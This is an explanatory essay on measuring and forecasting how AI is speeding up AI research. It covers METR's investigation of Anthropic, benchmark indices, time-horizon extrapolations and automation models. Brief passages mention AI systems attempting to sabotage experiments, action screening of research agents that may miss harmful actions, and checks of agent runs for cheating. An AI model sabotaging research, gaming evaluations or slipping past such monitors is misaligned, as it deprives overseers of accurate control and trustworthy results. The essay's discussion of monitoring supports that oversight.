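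| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, reviewing AI work and so on | Hours reveal little about quality |
| Defects | The share of AI-generated work with faults, by level of review | Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a fault |
| Subversion incidents | AI systems' attempts to undermine real research | A successful attempt may go unnoticed |
| Staff numbers and performance | How many researchers a company has and how much their output varies | AI may make people more valuable before it replaces them |
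| Use of compute | How a company divides its compute among research activities | The categories overlap |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a share of all research spending | Changes in chip prices or salaries also affect it |
| AI permissions | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Permission does not show how often they do it |

The indicators are most useful together. Anthropic says it screens every action before its research agents carry it out. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform, and the screening blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, according to Reuters. That is over 21,000 blocked actions in a month. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the screening misses a lot. Red-teaming would help show which, because the company would know how many harmful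 actions the test agents had attempted.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that even a good check on automated screening does not test whether people understand the research. It also notes that Anthropic has not proposed levels at which its published figures would trigger limits on automation.

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially helpful to forecasters because they would considerably narrow the range for the 45-fold figure. In Kwa's model, code is a poor substitute for other work if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and a good substitute if they spend 83%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to categorize what is on a researcher's screen, though it would need safeguards for employees' privacy.

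Companies could also report separately on safety research and capability research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Among research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

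Some of the most informative indicators are also the most sensitive. A company may not want competitors to know how it makes its largest decisions, or the public to know how often its AI systems have tried to sabotage an experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies report these indicators confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry.

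## Measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Agent-hours and lines of code measure how much work AI does, but a company could run agents all day without improving its models any faster than before. To find out whether progress has sped up, a forecaster has to put successive models on a common scale and compare their recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. Outsiders can rarely do this well, because a company's newest models may not be public yet. METR got a closer look at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

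### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw employee surveys and test results for unreleased models. However, they did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's own measurements.

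METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so its report does not confirm Anthropic's figure of about 6% for safety work.

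### How an index combines benchmarks

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI created to compare models across many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, new models all score near 100%. Averaging several benchmarks doesn't solve this, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a model tested on easier ones could get a high average.

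Epoch AI's index borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard each benchmark is.

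Suppose the steepness is 1 for every benchmark. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, so the newer model is two points higher. The newer model scores only 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is two points harder than the easy one. If the latest model then scores 88% on the hard benchmark, it is four points above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The real index links many models and benchmarks this way and rescales the results to give convenient numbers.

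The speed of progress is the number of index points the best models gain per year. When the index rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. If models gain points twice as fast, the time horizon takes half as long to double.

### How much faster models are improving

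METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra describes the earlier period as the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) compared Anthropic's pace with that of a year ago, but METR's baseline covers about 19 months.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers the uncertainty in fitting trend lines to noisy scores with one method of analysis. Other methods METR tried gave estimates from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

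The estimate depends partly on models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. He grants that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, its largest line of models, with no lasting change in the rate.

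When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the true speedup is less than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right. A forecaster who assumes that progress has doubled in speed should therefore also run the forecast with 1.4.

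### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

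METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much are mostly redacted, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic's researchers did not all agree. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, counted eleven whom METR quoted. Two of them mentioned hiring, which one considered the most important cause and the other ranked in the top two. A third favored a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

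A more specific rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a training method that had already sped up progress at OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers reward for correct results during training so that they learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed strong evidence of an acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models.

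After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke this acceleration down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025, a change visible even in the public index. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so the cause might be the same.

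This is a serious alternative, at least for how Anthropic's acceleration began, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But Cotra distinguishes what started the faster pace from what keeps it going, and Anthropic's agents, which are far better than OpenAI's were in 2024, may be helping to sustain it. If Anthropic merely caught up, its progress should settle into a steeper straight line, as OpenAI's did, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up research. A year of scores is not enough to tell which is happening, especially when the error bars are large.

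A single large jump can also look like faster progress. Suppose models had been gaining 15 points a year, and a company then released a much bigger model that added seven more. That year's gain would be 22 points, about one and a half times the usual amount, even if nothing else had changed. When dprkay redrew METR's chart to allow for a jump at the arrival of Mythos, the later trend was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Allowing ten more weeks for Mythos to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69. These are a forum user's fits to a small number of models, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the acceleration. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

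### Working back to the speed of researchers

Cotra derived her labor uplift of about ten from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her figure depends on several assumptions.

She treats progress in capabilities as growth in effective compute, and assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The growth rates of training compute and software efficiency add up (on a logarithmic scale). If software supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth, and overall progress is now *A* times as fast, then software efficiency must be growing

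*m* = 1 + (*A* − 1) / *s*

times as fast as before. For a doubling, this gives Cotra's figures of 3 (if *s* is one half) and 2.5 (if it is two thirds). METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration lowers them to 2.6 and 2.2, still within her range of two to three.

Her next assumption is about how labor and experiments combine. In the formula she uses, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the speed of software progress is proportional to labor raised to the power *w*, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 1 − *w*. The weight *w* measures how much labor matters. AI adds no experiment compute, so the required labor uplift is

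*U* = *m*^(1/*w*).

Cotra's equal weights make *w* one half, which gives her range of four to nine. The result changes a lot with the weight:

| Weight of labor | Uplift if software improves 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| One half | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 |

If labor matters less, researchers must become much faster to produce the same gain, because experiments hold them back more.

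The formula also assumes that more labor can always make up for a lack of experiments, though with diminishing effect. If labor is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights), even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the speed of software progress, and a 1.8-fold speed-up would need a ninefold uplift. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore takes the observed acceleration as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits research, but adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later. The acceleration is evidence against those claims only if AI caused most of it.

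This calculation magnifies errors in METR's estimate. With equal weights, and with software supplying half of the earlier growth, an overall acceleration of 1.3 requires an uplift of 2.6. An acceleration of 1.4 requires 3.2, a doubling requires nine, and a tripling requires 25. METR considers everything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising, so its result is compatible with researchers working anywhere from 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

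Cotra's last step, from between four and nine to about ten, comes from assuming that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this. Suppose that both doubled every year. With equal weights, the combined research input also doubled every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady.

If software improves twice as fast, researchers use up two years' worth of ideas in one year, so the combined input of labor and compute has to grow fourfold that year. Experiment compute only doubles, so labor must grow eightfold, since the square root of 8 × 2 is 4. Hiring doubles labor, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of four. An uplift that started at four would have to reach eight after six months and sixteen after a year to maintain the new pace. These growth rates are invented, but they show why the acceleration would fade if the uplift stayed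 constant, and why Cotra's figure for today is higher than her figure for the start.

She notes that an uplift of ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed badly. Code output offers a better comparison. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents in mid-2026 was an uplift of about 2.5. If we run Cotra's calculation forwards from that figure, with equal weights and software supplying half of the earlier growth, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. For the more recent 45-fold rise in code, Kwa's formulas give uplifts of roughly four to twelve, which would make overall progress 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast. The evidence from code is therefore compatible with METR's result but does not require an uplift as high as ten. An uplift between three and ten fits both kinds of evidence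 reasonably well.

### Why METR's estimate could be wrong

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and its report lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

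Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than it published, and that the index scores are the part Anthropic allowed it to show. That may be right, since METR says it learned more from other evidence. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together, so publishing everything might not settle the question. METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and it says it could lose access in the future because it is willing to criticise redactions.

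Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. In the formula above, with a steepness of 1, a one-point improvement raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%. A few faulty questions could easily hide a gain that small, or make one appear. Newer and harder benchmarks help, but good ones are difficult to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models at METR and also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

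METR's ratio depends just as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. dprkay reads the newer trend as a gain of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the normal rate was 20 and Anthropic was unusually slow in 2024 and 2025, progress is now only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, and it uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

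Finally, the index covers well-specified tasks, which have clear correct answers. METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks tracks broader real-world abilities. Much of research is not well specified, particularly choosing what to work on. METR found that AI working alone was not yet producing major advances in the core work of training models, although some researchers saw early hints that it might. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress doubled while people were still essential to the most important work.

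### Whether public discoveries have sped up

If AI makes research faster, discoveries outside the AI companies might also be coming faster. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI with the discoveries. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

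The change was sharpest in computer security, where people reported far more flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Number of the 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed, 9 more possible |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

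Counting all security flaws overstates the change in what matters, because the number of severe flaws generally rose less. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45%, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%. But attackers may start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably sped up too, though this was harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the main preprint site in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but more papers need not mean more important results. Cunningham and Rush also checked five established lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve so far in 2026. They consider this only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

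The study found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the closest of the three fields to AI research. It followed seven long-running efforts to make programs faster or better, including the chess engine Stockfish, which has improved by around 50 rating points a year since 2013. The most relevant effort is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on the same hardware. By August, the contest had recorded five contributions from AI, accounting for a fairly small share of the total improvement. However, progress became more regular in September 2025, and some contestants may have used AI without crediting it.

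Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. People may have spent much more money using AI to find security flaws than using it to improve algorithms. AI may also be less suited to some problems, or the records may be too poor to reveal a change.

Secrecy is an especially plausible explanation in AI research. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. A company that found many such savings would have commercial reasons to keep most of them secret. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, which could slow contestants who rely on it without slowing Anthropic's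 own researchers.

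## Extending a trend to a date

The simplest way to turn measurements into a date is to choose a measure, fit a curve to its past growth and extend the curve until it reaches the milestone. If the measure doubles at regular intervals, then

time left = doubling time × log₂(target / present value).

A measure that is now 10 must double three times to reach 80, which takes a year and a half if it doubles every six months. The forecaster needs only a starting value, a doubling time and a target, but any of the three can be wrong.

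Forecasters have most often extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project considered the time horizon the best benchmark then available for forecasting very capable AI systems, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Unlike an ordinary test score, a time horizon has no maximum.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the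 task. The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the success rate is one half. If *k* is 0.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and on 24% of tasks that take a working month of 167 hours.

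The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

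METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the code would need less time, so a 16-hour horizon corresponds to less than 16 hours of that employee's work.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It re-estimated the trend in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

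| Models included in the fit | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster when the trend starts in a later year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already found a shorter doubling time in 2025 than in 2024.

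The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. With the new set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models had not changed.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart again in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

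This allows a rough check of the January trends. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A year of growth would have raised that to about 19 hours if the horizon doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 90 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If a work week is 40 hours, the middle trend came closest. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks in between, but it is a reason not to adopt the fastest recent trend just because it is recent.

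The same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so any trend that starts with it includes some of this easier growth.

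Still, the easy stretch can't explain all of the recent speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between them, entirely above the easy stretch, although two models from one company are weak evidence.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more, because some people are much faster than others. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that kind raises or lowers the whole trend line without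 changing its slope, so it shifts the forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at a doubling time of 105 days. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger participants had taken the harder tasks, which would also affect the slope.

### A worked example

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or about 3.4 doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours. The table below repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval, with doubling times of 105 days, which is close to recent estimates, and the original seven months.

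| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months (June 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months (March 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months (September 2026) | 11 months (February 2027) |

These dates only illustrate the method. They span two years even though they all use the same measure, model and target. The earliest has already passed, and METR's November figure of about a work week suggests that no public model had reached a month by then.

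Restarting the extrapolation from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 leaves about two doublings to reach a working month. The horizon would get there around the middle of 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. METR's original extrapolation in 2025 gave 2030, as Kwa writes in a note for METR (2026). Even the slower rate now gives an earlier date, because the horizon has since grown faster than that extrapolation predicted.

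### Four extrapolations from November 2026

A working month is a convenient target, but not one of the milestones for automated research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues instead extrapolated four other measures to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

| Measure | How they extended it | Date for SAR |
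|---|---|---|
| Research taste | A straight line at the recent, faster rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift, as staff report it | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The recent change in how much of the company's research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | A straight line for the growing effect of each point | July or December 2027 |

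The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. This extrapolation assumes no further acceleration, but it still gives an early date because recent progress has been much faster than the historical rate.

The uplift extrapolation starts from staff estimates of their own productivity, which are probably too high, but on an exponential curve this error shifts the date fairly little. Suppose the uplift is now 12, as Anthropic staff informally report, and doubles every five months, roughly the pace implied by their earlier figure of 4 in March and 12 in the autumn. It would then reach 100 in about 15 months. If the true figure today is only 6, it would reach 100 five months later. Raising the target from 100 to 200 would also add five months, and nobody knows what uplift corresponds to a SAR.

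For the automation levels, the shape of the curve matters more. Anthropic estimates that the share of work Claude led rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 90% around the end of 2027. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same points reaches 90% in February 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, so even 100% on this measure would fall short of a SAR.

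The last extrapolation concerns how much AI's uplift to software research productivity grows with each point a model gains on the capabilities index. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point now multiplies the uplift by more than earlier points did, and they extend that increase. Small differences in the gain per point compound quickly. At dprkay's figure of 29 points a year, a gain of 5% per point would multiply the uplift by about four in a year, and 8% by about nine. The December date follows if the staff's reports of their uplift are accurate. The July date follows if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, in which case the whole rise happened within twelve months and the trend is steeper.

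All four dates fall within about a year of each other, but they are not independent evidence. They rely heavily on Anthropic's recent progress, on what its staff say and on how its own models rate their contribution. If Anthropic's recent speed-up was a single jump, several of the dates would all move later. The dates could also be too late, because these simple extrapolations mostly leave out the further speed-up that automation would cause. The group's full model includes that further speed-up and gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration.

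### Choosing the end point

If the doubling time is steady, each doubling of the required horizon postpones the date by one doubling time. A forecaster who thinks automated research needs AI systems that can do year-long projects, rather than month-long ones, has to add more than three and a half doublings, or about a year at 105 days per doubling.

The required reliability matters just as much. On the curve with *k* equal to 0.5, a model's 80% horizon is one sixteenth of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length four doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about 14 months later at the fast pace. A gap of that size is realistic, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%.

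Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to notice. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the same curve would put the 98% horizon at 24 seconds. That number is not a reliable estimate, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the extremes well. According to Kwa, estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty.

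The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained, while most projects that last months require people to work together. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project entirely alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. Results on the earlier tasks can't show which, because those tasks involved no conversation with a person.

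### Benchmark tasks and company work

METR's original tasks have clear goals and results that a computer can score. This makes them unusually easy to train for, because developers can use the same kind of task in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct result. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check.

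Time horizons vary even among tasks that can be scored automatically. Kwa reports in a note for METR that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

Judgment appears to be harder still for models. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A SAR needs research taste, so a long time horizon on coding tasks is better evidence that an Automated Coder is near than that a SAR is near.

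*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. It used scores on the capabilities index to infer METR horizons at 80% success, then compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal figures at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The best models available on 1 September 2026 had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours.

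The gap is probably real but may be smaller than this. METR did not measure those long horizons, and the conversion from index scores adds errors. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could shorten the measured horizon a lot.

If the gap stays at a factor of 33, the forecast only needs to be moved back by about five doublings, or 17 months at 105 days each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to work inside AI companies, and a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a different trend, but companies could settle the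 question by publishing such figures regularly.

Even an accurate horizon for company work would not directly measure the speed of research. An AI system whose horizon has doubled may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take longer to fix. Kwa therefore suggests recording how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

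### When the tasks are too easy

A horizon is hard to estimate when a model succeeds on nearly every task. The curve then crosses 50% near the longest tasks, where a few lucky or unlucky results can move the crossing point a lot. Cotra reported in March 2026 that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The starting value in the worked example is at that limit.

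Todd inferred a higher starting value for Mythos Preview, about 40 hours, from the relationship between horizons and Anthropic's capabilities index, though the longest task in METR's set took only 30 hours. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 brings forward the date of a one-month horizon by four to five months at the fast pace.

The obvious solution is to use longer tasks, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive. METR's January set included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. The lengths of the rest were estimates. If METR consistently overestimated how long these tasks take, new models would appear to be improving faster than they really were.

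### Growth that is not exponential

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, but growth showed no sign of slowing. However, the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far does not rule out a later slowdown.

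There is a plausible reason to expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Companies could expand it quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, perhaps to the old doubling time of seven months. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

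Growth might also be faster than exponential. An AI system that could do any intellectual task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Todd describes a related argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for projects of several weeks should soon manage projects of several months. One of his readers replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who handles multiweek tasks well can't necessarily lead a project that lasts years.

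The shape of the curve matters far more over many doublings than over a few. The table below starts from 16 hours, with a first doubling of 105 days, and uses 6,000 hours for three working years.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 10 months | 20 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 30 months |
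| 10% more time than the one before | 13 months | 43 months |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite in less than three years. Measurement error for individual models is so large that the past data can hardly distinguish between these rows. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, and that varying this parameter alone within its plausible range moves the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

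## Modelling how automation speeds up further automation

A trend line leaves out the causes of the growth. If AI does a rising share of research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the trend gets steeper before it reaches the target. Suppose a measure has been doubling every six months and has four doublings to go. Extrapolating the trend gives two years to the target. If automation makes progress 1.25 times as fast during the first doubling, and 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast during the next three, the four doublings take less than 14 months.

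A trend line can also give too early a date. Recent growth has depended on companies hiring quickly and buying far more chips each year, and they can't keep that up forever. A forecaster who adds AI's speedup to a trend from 2026 also counts part of it twice, because the trend already includes some help from AI. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues corrected a similar mistake in their model, which had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would have managed without AI. This would have made the model's dates too early.

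A model can represent feedback and slowing inputs separately. The price is that the forecaster has to guess how strong each of them is.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In a February 2026 note for METR, Kwa described a model that took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations. The first is for the speed at which software efficiency improves:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

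The second is for the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

*S*′ is the rate of change of *S*, and σ is the S-shaped curve σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| *f* | Share of tasks that AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
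| *L* | Human research labor | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| *C* | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly: from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| *α* | How strongly research output responds to labor | 12–35% of *α* + *ζ* |
| *ζ* | How strongly research output responds to compute | *α* + *ζ* is between 0.8 and 1 |
| *β* | How quickly further improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
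| *v* | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| *E* | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the other values |

In the first equation, the labor and compute terms together make up research output. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so as *f* rises, the same staff can put more labor into each remaining task. The last term describes how existing software affects further progress. If *β* were 0, steady research output would improve software by a constant percentage each year. If *β* is 1, the same output adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

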